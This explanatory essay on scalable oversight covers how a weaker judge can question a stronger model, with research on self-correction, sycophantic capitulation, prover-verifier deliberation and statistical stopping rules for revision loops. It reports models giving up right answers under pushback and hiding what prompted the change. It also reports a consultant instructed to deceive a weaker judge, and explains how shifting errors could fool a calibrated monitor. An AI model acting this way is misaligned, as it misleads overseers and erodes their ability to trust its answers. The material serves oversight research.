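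These requests give the model different information. A request for support shows the model which part of its argument the judge doubts, but adds no fact about the schedule. A named error, if it is real, gives the model a fact it may have missed and a test that the next version has to pass. "Are you sure?" contains no fact about the conference and suggests only that the user may be unhappy. A model trained on people's preferences may have learned to treat that as a reason to change its answer.

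Suppose an organiser sends back a schedule because Lee's panel seems to clash with another of Lee's commitments. The model can repair the schedule, for instance by moving the panel to 11:00 and checking that the room is free. It can also leave the schedule as it is and change only its argument, explaining that Lee could join the panel late. Or it can give way to please the organiser, who may be mistaken about the clash, by apologising and moving a session that was fine where it was. The organiser therefore cannot tell from an apology and a new schedule whether the model found a mistake.

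### When another revision helps

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose each revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *a*, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of answers is right before a revision, the share that is right afterwards is

*p* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability *a* and makes a correct answer wrong with probability *b*. Repeated revisions then move accuracy towards *a* / (*a* + *b*), so the same model improves a set of answers whose accuracy starts below this limit and worsens one that starts above it. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 75%. Accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 60% after one revision and 66% after two, while accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then to about 80%.

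Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated the two rates from a single revision, and the predicted curve closely matched accuracy over five revisions. The models were older ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. For each revision, the researchers asked the question again and showed the model only its previous answer.

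A revision raises accuracy on average only if

*a* / *b* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

As Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, this condition becomes much harder to meet as the starting accuracy rises. When 75% of answers are right, *a* must be more than three times *b*. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times *b*, so if revisions spoil more than about 5% of right answers, even fixing every wrong one would not make up for the loss. Routinely asking for revisions therefore makes least sense when the consultant is usually right.

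A judge can do better by choosing which answers to send back. If the judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and sends back the rest, one revision changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *a* − *p* × (1 − *t*) × *b*

Ana, the hypothetical judge, accepts 96% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, she sends back 6 wrong answers and 3.6 right ones out of every 100. With the same *a* and *b* as before, revision fixes 1.8 of the wrong answers and spoils 0.36 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by about 1.4 points. Sending back all 100 answers would lower accuracy by 6 points.

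In practice the two rates will not stay constant. The first round probably removes the easiest errors and leaves harder ones, and in an ordinary chat the model's input also includes its earlier replies and the judge's objections. The formula leaves out the judge's final decision. Each new version is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted, as *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows for automated systems.

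### Asking the model to check its own work

If the judge offers no new information, any improvement has to come from the model rechecking its answer. In an experiment published in 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculated from these totals that GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones. In another version, GPT-4 revised only the wrong answers, so it could not spoil any right ones. It fixed four of the nine, raising the total to 195. A judge who can tell which answers are wrong would protect the right ones in the same way.

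More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction both with and without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising beyond the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated after that. Liu and Meng (2026) tested newer models in *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* and found that GPT-5 lost 1.8 points while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6. Only Opus, o3-mini and o4-mini did not get worse. Even Opus's small gain gives little reason to ask a strong model to check itself repeatedly.

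Strong models start with fewer errors to fix, but the errors they make may be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, compared three models over repeated rounds. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model reached correction rates of 68% and 61% by the third round, while a DeepSeek model stopped improving after the first, at 20%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest included mistakes in how the model set up the problem, which it would not find by checking its arithmetic. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

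Models also seem to be less critical of their own work than of work from other sources. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models used words such as "but" or "however", which tend to introduce a correction. They used 180% more of these words on one set of problems, and 74% more on another, when the error came from outside than when it was in their own output. A judge might therefore get a more useful check by pasting the answer into a new conversation as somebody else's work.

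### Giving way to pushback

Questions like "Are you sure?" can also make answers worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested one small model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Under pushback, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. If these rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would fall to around a quarter, however high it started.

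The most effective kind of pressure depended on the model. Plain doubt overturned more of Qwen's answers than an appeal to authority or emotion did, but an emotional appeal overturned more of Llama's answers than plain doubt did.

Larger models change their answers less often when challenged, but they still do it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. Even o3, a reasoning model, accepted the false claim in 18% of trials.

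*Not One Belief* (2026) found that revision worked particularly badly for short factual answers. Challenges that offered no alternative answer turned some right answers wrong, but neither these challenges nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model can redo a sum but can't work out a date it can't recall.

#### Rechecking or surrendering

The most detailed recent comparison, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), suggests that models respond to pushback in quite different ways. It tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by replaying the same conversation with and without a single sentence of pushback. Models sometimes change an answer when merely asked for it again, so the paper measured the effect of the pushback as the difference in how often the model changed its answer between the two versions.

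On 240 short moral stories, some models changed their answers more often when a user stated the opposite opinion, and others when a user only disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 points, while a hesitant challenge raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the challenge by 21.7. Across ten models, the rankings by susceptibility to each kind of pressure were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either kind.

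Pushback had by far the largest effect on stories where a model had given mixed answers when asked repeatedly. This may be reasonable, since the model had no settled view on those stories. But pushback also changed some consistent answers. In one story, the narrator cleans an open wound by pouring water on it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times the researchers asked, then called it wrong after one sentence of disagreement.

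The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated after pushback on these problems. It showed new working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70–91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and about 85–94% of the replies with new working ended with the right answer. After a hesitant challenge, the rate at which it gave up wrong answers was 65 percentage points higher than the rate for right ones.

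Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when a user stated the opposite opinion, usually without visibly recalculating. It changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no new working. A count of changed answers would not show that revision helped the other model but harmed Haiku 4.5. A judge can at least look for new working before trusting a change.

The model's confidence in a revised answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which models abandoned a right answer under group pressure or after text giving a wrong answer appeared in the prompt. The models typically gave the wrong answer a probability of about 0.92. When the text had no named source, they also usually justified the change with arguments about the question itself, without mentioning the text that had prompted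 it. A judge would see what looked like an ordinary correction.

Training a model to stand firm solves only part of the problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence, and argues that suppressing the first can weaken the second. In the simple model, *a* and *b* are both zero for a consultant that never changes its answer.

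#### What a request for support can do

When a judge asks for more support, the model adds a longer argument to the conversation, and that argument can affect later revisions. Huang and Zhang tested this on 21 arithmetic problems by replacing Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply with one they had written. Compared with no pushback, pushback made the model abandon the right answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often when the reply contained a full and correct derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it gave just the calculated value and the conclusion.

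A derivation with one false step gave a wrong answer similar protection. It reduced the effect of two kinds of challenge by 29 and 41 points compared with a wrong value alone, though Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the false derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies to those challenges. The benefit for right answers was unclear on a fresh set of problems, so the finding may not generalize. Still, it suggests a risk in asking for a fuller argument before challenging an answer, because the argument may make an error harder to correct.

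### What a named error adds

Specific feedback can raise *a* considerably. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of flawed answers with and without feedback about the flaw. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% of the time with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. On 2,000 answers with faults the researchers had introduced, the large model improved from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one from 42.7% to 77.9%.

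These figures measure only whether the revision fixed a particular fault. A revised schedule that resolved Lee's clash but created another would still count as a success. The feedback concerned real problems, so the experiment does not show what happens when the judge is mistaken.

That is a serious gap for scalable oversight, where the judge is less capable than the model it oversees. An experiment by Reitich gives some idea of the danger. Two models answered the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solved each one again after reading the other's worked solution. Llama 3.2 was right 83.8% of the time at first, and Mistral 34.6%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 85.2%. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed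 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%.

Nobody told the models that the solutions were corrections, and both models are weak by current standards. Still, the experiment shows how a stronger model can do worse when given detailed advice that is often wrong. It is safer for the organiser to report the two overlapping entries, which anyone can check, than to propose a new timetable for the afternoon. Neutral wording also helps. "Compare Lee's two entries and tell me whether they overlap" gives the model the same information as "You've double-booked Lee", but puts less pressure on it to agree if the organiser has misread the schedule.

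There is less evidence from people who question a model and get it to change its answer. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, ordinary questioning sometimes led the model to switch from a wrong answer to the right one. But they examined only conversations about questions the model initially got wrong, so the results don't show how often participants talked it out of a right answer.

### Accepting only answers that do not change

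If a model often changes its answer for bad reasons, an answer that survives questioning unchanged might deserve more trust. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested this idea in a procedure they call Prover-Verifier Deliberation. The prover, which corresponds to the consultant, and the verifier, which corresponds to the judge, were both language models. No human took part in any experiment.

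The consultant chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short explanation. The judge then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest. After a challenge, the consultant can defend the claim or change its answer. In most versions, the exchange ends in rejection if the judge has not accepted by its twelfth turn. The researchers treat an answer as reliable only if the judge accepts it and the consultant never changed its answer.

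A consultant can, however, keep its answer and change its argument. In one published exchange about designing a test kit for a retrovirus, the consultant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, claimed that laboratories must convert the virus's RNA to DNA before sequencing it. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet kept its answer but weakened the claim, saying only that conversion is the standard method for diagnostic kits, and Haiku accepted this. The answer was right, although the original argument was overstated. But a consultant could also defend a wrong answer this way, by giving up each claim that the judge refutes.

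The table gives results from Zhang and colleagues, who draw on the same experiments. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers expert knowledge in many fields, and the researchers used 513 of its multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Consultant / judge | Right if accepted unchanged | Right otherwise | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
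|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

On GPQA, when the judge accepted an answer unchanged, that was a strong sign the answer was right for the first two pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right so often that acceptance added little information, and the 6.6-point gap between its two groups could be due to chance.

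On HLE, the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right 7.1 points less often than the others. The 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so acceptance may have been uninformative. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the answers accepted unchanged were right 27.9 points more often than the others on the same questions, yet the judge still accepted 37% of wrong first answers unchanged. A third pair, Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6, was right on 40.0% of the HLE questions. Sedoc and colleagues report that the answers accepted unchanged in this pair were right 4.3 points more often than the others, but Zhang and colleagues leave this figure out because the records do not show which answers changed.

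Sedoc and colleagues argue that a judge who doesn't know the subject can still catch a faulty derivation by asking how one step follows from another, but will find it hard to catch a false fact that is stated confidently. In chemistry, where many questions need long derivations, every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted unchanged was right, but these were only 16% of the chemistry answers, or about 15 questions.

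#### Did the questioning improve the answers?

The published counts also allow a comparison of the consultant's first and final answers. On GPQA, Sonnet 4.6 went from 151 right answers to 147, GPT-5.4 from 153 to 154, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 190 to 187. On HLE, where the consultants started out much less accurate, Sonnet went from 96 to 103 and GPT-5.5 from 215 to 234. This fits the simple model's prediction that revision helps most when many answers are wrong. But most of the changes are tiny, and the net figures don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The procedure was mainly useful for picking out reliable answers, which is also how Sedoc and colleagues present it.

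The accuracy of the answers that Haiku, the judge, accepted unchanged varied between runs. In one run, it accepted 108 of 198 answers unchanged, and 93.5% of those were right. In another run with the same two models, it accepted 77%, and 84.2% of those were right. When instructed to challenge answers by default, it accepted 65%, and 89.9% of those were right. Without that instruction, Haiku could accept an answer before asking any questions, so not every answer it accepted unchanged had survived a challenge.

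A stricter judge may help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. When Sedoc and colleagues replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the judge of Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were still right 97.3% of the time, while the gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers grew from 6.6 to 17.3 points. They credit the new judge's persistence, but this version also gave the consultant up to six attempts at each question, which may also have contributed.

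Asking the same model repeatedly, without a judge, worked about as well. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 each GPQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The two methods made partly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. On 54% of the questions, all eight answers agreed and Haiku, instructed to challenge by default, also accepted the answer unchanged. Of these answers, 96.3% were right.

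#### Deliberately wrong answers

In all of these runs, the consultant was trying to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues added two tests in which Sonnet 4.6 had the right answer to each GPQA question but was instructed to defend a wrong one. Haiku 4.5, the judge, was not told about the deception. In the first test, Sonnet chose a plausible wrong answer and argued for it, and Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In the second, the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%). The difference between the two tests could easily be due to chance.

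Sonnet never switched to the right answer in these runs, so every wrong answer that Haiku accepted would have counted as reliable. The tests also covered only two sets of instructions, and a model trained to get past this judge might do much better.

Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same set of questions, 7 of 47 (14.9%). The comparison is rough, because the deception tests included many questions that Sonnet normally gets right, and Haiku may have known the answers to the easier ones itself. But it fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that a consultant's own mistakes are harder to catch than wrong answers it was assigned to defend.

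## Why repeated review lets wrong answers through, and when to stop

A judge in a revision loop can keep sending an answer back until a version looks good enough, and a wrong answer has to look good enough only once. Suppose that each look at a wrong answer has a 5% chance of ending in acceptance, whatever happened on earlier looks. The chance that the judge has accepted a wrong answer after *n* looks is

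1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for ten looks and 64% for twenty. The error can differ each time. An organiser may reject nine faulty schedules, each for a good reason, and then miss the fault in the tenth.

In practice, a judge's repeated looks are rarely independent. Suppose a judge never accepts half of all wrong answers and has a 10% chance of accepting each of the others on each look. The average chance of acceptance per look is still 5%, but the judge accepts only 33% of wrong answers within ten looks and 44% within twenty, and can't accept more than 50% however many looks there are. Rereading one answer probably resembles this case. A revision loop may be closer to independent looks, since the judge can miss something new in each version.

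### The likeness to repeated testing

A scientist who tests a useless drug once at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the scientist instead tests after every batch of patients and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 19% with ten tests and 25% with twenty (Pocock, 1978, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*). With unlimited testing, a false positive is certain. If the tests were independent, the chance would be 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. The actual figures are lower because each test includes all the earlier patients, so successive results are similar.

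Researchers commonly, and often innocently, check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted doing this (cited in Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*). A judge who asks for revisions until one seems right is doing much the same thing.

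Pocock's remedy was to fix the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. Ten tests at about the 1% level carry the same overall risk as one test at 5%. A judge could use a cruder version, because the chance of accepting a wrong answer over several looks is never more than the sum of the chances at each look. Ten looks at 0.5% each give at most 5%, even if the looks are not independent. But the judge would have to know the chance of accepting a wrong answer at each look, and a judge that strict would probably reject many right answers too.

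### The general result

Cho and Sun study automatic systems in which a model produces one candidate answer after another and an evaluator scores each. A simple stopping rule converts each score into a p-value, *p*ₜ, which is small when the score is unusually high for a failure, and releases the first answer for which *p*ₜ is at most some level α. Their Proposition 2 concerns tasks that the system cannot solve, which they write as F = 0. Suppose that in round *t* the chance that *p*ₜ ≤ α is at least *c*ₜ, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Then

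P(release by round T | F = 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T))

If the sum of the risks in each round grows without limit, the system is certain to release a wrong answer eventually. With a 5% risk in every round, the formula puts the chance that it has done so at no less than 39% after ten rounds and 63% after twenty. The exact figures are about 40% and 64%.

A wrong release can be certain eventually even if the risk falls every round. If the risk is 5% in the first round, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum of the risks still grows without limit, although the formula guarantees only a 14% chance of a wrong release after ten rounds and 31% after a thousand. If the risk instead halves every round, the sum never exceeds 10%, and neither does the overall chance of a wrong release. Repeated review can therefore be safe if the judge becomes harder to fool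 quickly enough. The risk would rise instead if the judge grew tired or the consultant learned what the judge overlooks.

### Tasks the system can solve and tasks it cannot

Cho and Sun call a task feasible if the system can eventually produce a reliable solution to it, and infeasible if it can't. Feasibility depends on the model and evaluator as well as the task, so a better model can make an infeasible task feasible. A wrong early draft may be a step towards a right answer if the task is feasible, but if it is infeasible, releasing any answer is an error and extra rounds only add risk. They aim to keep the chance of releasing any answer on an infeasible task below a chosen limit, α.

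Late acceptances deserve less trust than early ones because the judge can't tell which tasks are feasible. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are feasible. In each round, the judge accepts a right answer on 60% of the feasible tasks still open and a wrong answer on 5% of the infeasible ones still open. The first round yields 48 right answers and 1 wrong one. The fourth yields about 3.1 right and 0.9 wrong. The sixth yields about 0.5 right and 0.8 wrong, so an answer accepted then is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the judge should stop after three rounds.

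Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write new programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a larger set. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. At the same four-to-one ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computing was free. The models were older and started afresh each time instead of revising, but a revision loop would also leave the hard tasks for later attempts.

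### Evidence as a fair bet

Cho and Sun's remedy is to accumulate evidence over the rounds in an e-process, a running total that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. The hypothesis being tested is that the task is infeasible. If that is true, the total's expected value after the next round is never higher than its current value, so a high total is evidence that the system can solve the task.

*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) explains the idea with a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets in every round. If the game is fair, no betting strategy or stopping rule makes money on average. So if the gambler turns the dollar into sixteen, we have some reason to doubt that the game is fair.

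Ville's inequality makes this exact. As *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) recounts, it goes back to Ville's doctoral thesis of 1939. For an e-process E₁, E₂, …, if the hypothesis is true,

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α in any round) ≤ α

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. If the chance were 15%, a gambler who stopped at $10 would end with at least $1.50 on average, but the average in a fair game stays at $1. A gambler who stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin has exactly a 1/16 chance of reaching $16, because that takes four wins in a row.

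The inequality covers all rounds together, so the gambler can check the total as often as they like. A lost bet leaves less money for later bets, whereas under the simple stopping rule an unconvincing answer carries no penalty and the judge considers the next one afresh.

### From scores to a decision

Cho and Sun turn an evaluator's scores into bets as follows.

1. Before using the system, run it on similar tasks and identify its wrong answers with a stronger check. Store the scores of the wrong answers that scored well.
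2. In each round, compare the current score with the *n* stored ones:

   *p*ₜ = (1 + number of stored failures that scored at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

3. Convert *p*ₜ into a payout, using a formula that pays more for smaller values and averages no more than 1 if *p*ₜ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the payouts from all rounds so far to get Eₜ.
5. Release the current answer if Eₜ reaches 1/α. If that has not happened by the last permitted round, release nothing.

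Storing only high-scoring failures matters because obviously bad answers would make a mediocre score look impressive by comparison. In a trial run on infeasible tasks, at most 20% of p-values should have been 0.20 or lower. The actual share was 42% when the pool included every failure and 11% when it included only the top-scoring 55%.

The following three rounds use invented numbers, with 99 stored failures and a payout of 1/(2√*p*). The limit on false releases is α = 10%, so the total has to reach 10.

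| Round | Stored failures scoring at least as high | *p*ₜ | Payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |

The simple rule would have released the first answer, since 0.04 is below 0.10. The e-process releases none of the three. The poor second score cut the total by more than a third, and even the third answer, which outscored every stored failure, did not raise the total to 10. A fourth round with *p* = 0.09 would raise the total to 13.0 and trigger a release.

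*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold can be lower than 1/α if the maximum number of rounds is fixed in advance. The judge can still stop early, but continuing past that maximum may break the guarantee.

### The programming experiment

Cho and Sun tested the method on MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten programs in a row for each problem. Each program's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct.

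The final evaluation covered 178 problems. The model wrote at least one correct program for 148 of them and none for the other 30, which the researchers treated as infeasible. The pool held 170 failures from other problems.

The paper compares four stopping rules. The entropy rule releases a program when the model's average uncertainty while writing it is low. The stability rule releases the program once two scores in a row differ by at most one test and the latest is at least 80%. The one-step rule releases it as soon as *p*ₜ ≤ α, and the fourth rule uses the e-process. The table converts the published rates into numbers of problems.

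| Rule | Releases on 30 infeasible problems | Releases on 148 feasible problems | Wrong programs among these 148 | Average round of release (feasible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 23 | 116 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Stability | 7 | 138 | 4 | 2.5 |
| One-step, α = 0.20 | 2 | 147 | 4 | 1.4 |
| One-step, α = 0.10 or 0.05 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| E-process, α = 0.20 | 1 | 119 | 0 | 4.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 6.3 |
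| E-process, α = 0.05 | 0 | 110 | 1 | 7.2 |

The one-step rule could not release answers at the stricter levels because 24 of the stored failures had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score gave a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. The e-process could still release answers by combining several perfect scores. Each one multiplied the total by 1.559, so six in a row were enough to reach 10.

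At α = 0.20, the one-step rule releases the first program that passes every visible test. It released 143 correct programs and 6 wrong ones, while the e-process at α = 0.10 released 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. The e-process gave up 29 correct programs to avoid 6 wrong ones. If releasing nothing does neither harm nor good, that is worthwhile only when a wrong program does at least about five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

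The absence of false releases also leaves some uncertainty about safety. If the true rate of false releases were 10%, 30 infeasible problems would still produce none about 4% of the time. The method was less useful with fewer visible tests. At α = 0.10, it released answers for 65% of feasible problems with 20 tests and for none with 10.

### What the total is evidence for

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the release of programs on infeasible tasks. A high total is evidence that the system can solve the task, not that the current program is correct. In one published run, on a problem about finding the letter z inside words, the system alternated between correct and wrong programs. The total was 7.5 after a correct program in round seven, 8.9 after a wrong one in round eight and 13.8 after a correct one in round nine. The threshold was 10, so the method released the correct program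 from round nine. With a threshold of 8, it would have released the wrong program from round eight.

Nor does the guarantee directly limit the share of released answers that are wrong. That also depends on how common infeasible tasks are. If π₀ is their share, and the system releases on a share β of feasible tasks, then

share of releases that come from infeasible tasks ≤ π₀α / (π₀α + (1 − π₀)β)

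If 17% of problems are infeasible, as in the experiment, the release rate on the rest is 77% and α = 0.10, the limit is 2.6%. If 90% were infeasible, with the other values unchanged, the limit would be 54%. This matters for overseeing capable models because people may want help most with questions that the system often gets wrong.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a method for limiting the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted. The method uses complete past runs in which every answer is marked right or wrong, and compares each new answer's score with the scores of wrong answers in the same round of those runs. In a simulation where the scores became more misleading over time, 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong on average, against a limit of 10%. The paper also applies the method to protein design, where a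 structure predictor guided a 30-round search and AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute, determined which designs counted as correct.

### When the stored failures are a poor guide

Cho and Sun's guarantee depends on one assumption about the pool of stored failures. In every round of an infeasible task, the current score must be no more likely to reach any given level than a score picked at random from that pool, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

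One of their examples casts doubt on this assumption. On a pattern-matching problem, the model wrote a wrong program in all ten rounds, and every program passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Only 36 of the 170 stored failures had scored that well. If the assumption held, each round would have at most a 21% chance of such a score, and ten in a row would happen less than once in five million runs. A model that makes a mistake once is likely to make it again, and the method counts each repetition as new evidence.

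The ten-round limit prevented a false release in this run. The total was growing by 18.5% per round and would have passed 10 in round 14. Cho and Sun present the run as a success because the total had reached only 5.5 when the rounds ended. Their check on the pool could not have revealed the problem, because it combined p-values from many tasks and did not test whether one high score made the next more likely. Hegazy and colleagues' method allows any dependence between rounds within a run, since it does not multiply the evidence from different rounds.

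The assumption can also fail if the consultant changes. If the consultant in the experiment had learned to make a new kind of error that passed every visible test, each program with such an error would have multiplied the total by 1.559. The system would then have released a wrong answer in the sixth round every time, instead of at most 10% of the time. This can happen even if the new errors are no more serious than the old ones, as long as they get past the evaluator more often.

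Cho and Sun also calculate the effect of a small mismatch. Let ε be the largest difference between the actual probability of any result for *p*ₜ and the probability that the calibration assumes, and let M be the largest possible payout. The chance of a false release within T rounds is then at most

α × (1 + Mε)ᵀ

For the payout formula in the worked example, M is 5. Over ten rounds with α = 10%, a mismatch of 1% raises the limit to 16%, and a mismatch of 5% raises it to 93%, which guarantees very little.

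The remedy is to rebuild the pool of stored failures whenever the model, the evaluator or the kind of task changes. This requires someone to correctly identify new wrong answers. Extra tests can do this in programming, but there may be no stronger check for questions that only the consultant can answer. Hegazy and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it needs past runs that have known answers and are statistically interchangeable with the new run. Zhang and colleagues avoid stored failures by using an e-process with human checks whose error-rate limits follow from the task itself.

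### Using the method with a human judge

The evaluator in the programming experiment was a set of automatic tests, which always give the same program the same score. A human judge may score the same answer differently on a second reading, after arguing with the consultant, or when tired.

To apply the method, researchers would need to record a number from the judge in every round, such as the probability that the answer is right, before the judge decides what to do. They would also need the same judge's scores for answers known to be wrong, because scores from a careful judge would not keep a more trusting one from accepting wrong answers. The wrong answers should come from the same consultant and from every stage of revision, since a judge may react differently to a fifth version that meets four earlier objections than to a first draft.

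The most important thing to measure would be how a judge's score for a wrong answer depends on the rounds before it. If people grow more confident simply because they have seen an answer several times, or because the consultant has agreed with their objections, later scores will be too high and the total for wrong answers will grow. Researchers could test this by giving some judges a wrong answer as a first draft and others the same answer as a fifth revision.

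They would also need to know how often the method accepts right answers, since a rule that never accepts anything accepts no wrong answers. Coarse scores would make this harder, because if many wrong answers in the pool had received the judge's highest rating, that rating would be weak evidence that an answer is right, as a perfect test score was in the experiment.

To get a p-value as low as 0.01, a judge needs a pool of at least 99 stored failures. At 20 minutes each, collecting them would take 33 hours of reviewing wrong answers, plus time for the right answers that researchers would have to mix in so that the judge did not know what to expect. Researchers might have to start again after an update to the consultant.

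## What one untrusted adviser can prove to a weaker judge

The e-process guarantee holds only if a consultant's future mistakes resemble its past ones. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied a guarantee that holds whatever the consultant does. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover (here the consultant) exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier (the judge) to convince it that a statement is true. An interactive proof must meet two conditions:

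- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest consultant who follows the rules convinces the judge, always or almost always.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no consultant can convince the judge with more than a small probability δ.

The experiments in earlier sections measured how often judges accepted wrong answers from particular consultants. Soundness limits that rate for every possible consultant, including one trained to fool the judge.

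### Two balls and a hidden coin

Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to him. The consultant says that one is red and the other green. The judge can't see whether this is true, but he can test it:

1. He holds one ball in each hand and shows them to the consultant.
2. He puts his hands behind his back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he swaps the balls, and if it lands tails, he leaves them where they are.
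3. He shows the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.
4. If the consultant answers wrongly, he rejects the claim. Otherwise he starts another round.

If the colours differ, the consultant can see whether the red ball has changed hands and is right every time. If the balls are identical, the consultant sees the same thing after heads as after tails. Its answer can then be no better than a guess, so

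P(a liar passes *k* rounds) = (1/2)ᵏ

which is about 0.1% for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty.

The judge never learns to see colour, but the test works because he knows how the coin landed and the consultant doesn't. A lying consultant who could see the coin, or who noticed that the judge swapped the balls every second time, would pass every round.

Repetition helps the judge in the ball test because a false claim has to pass every round, whereas in a revision loop repetition helps wrong answers get through.

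The test proves only that the consultant can tell the balls apart. If both were red and one had a scratch the judge had missed, a lying consultant would still pass. The judge has to rule out every difference except colour before he starts.

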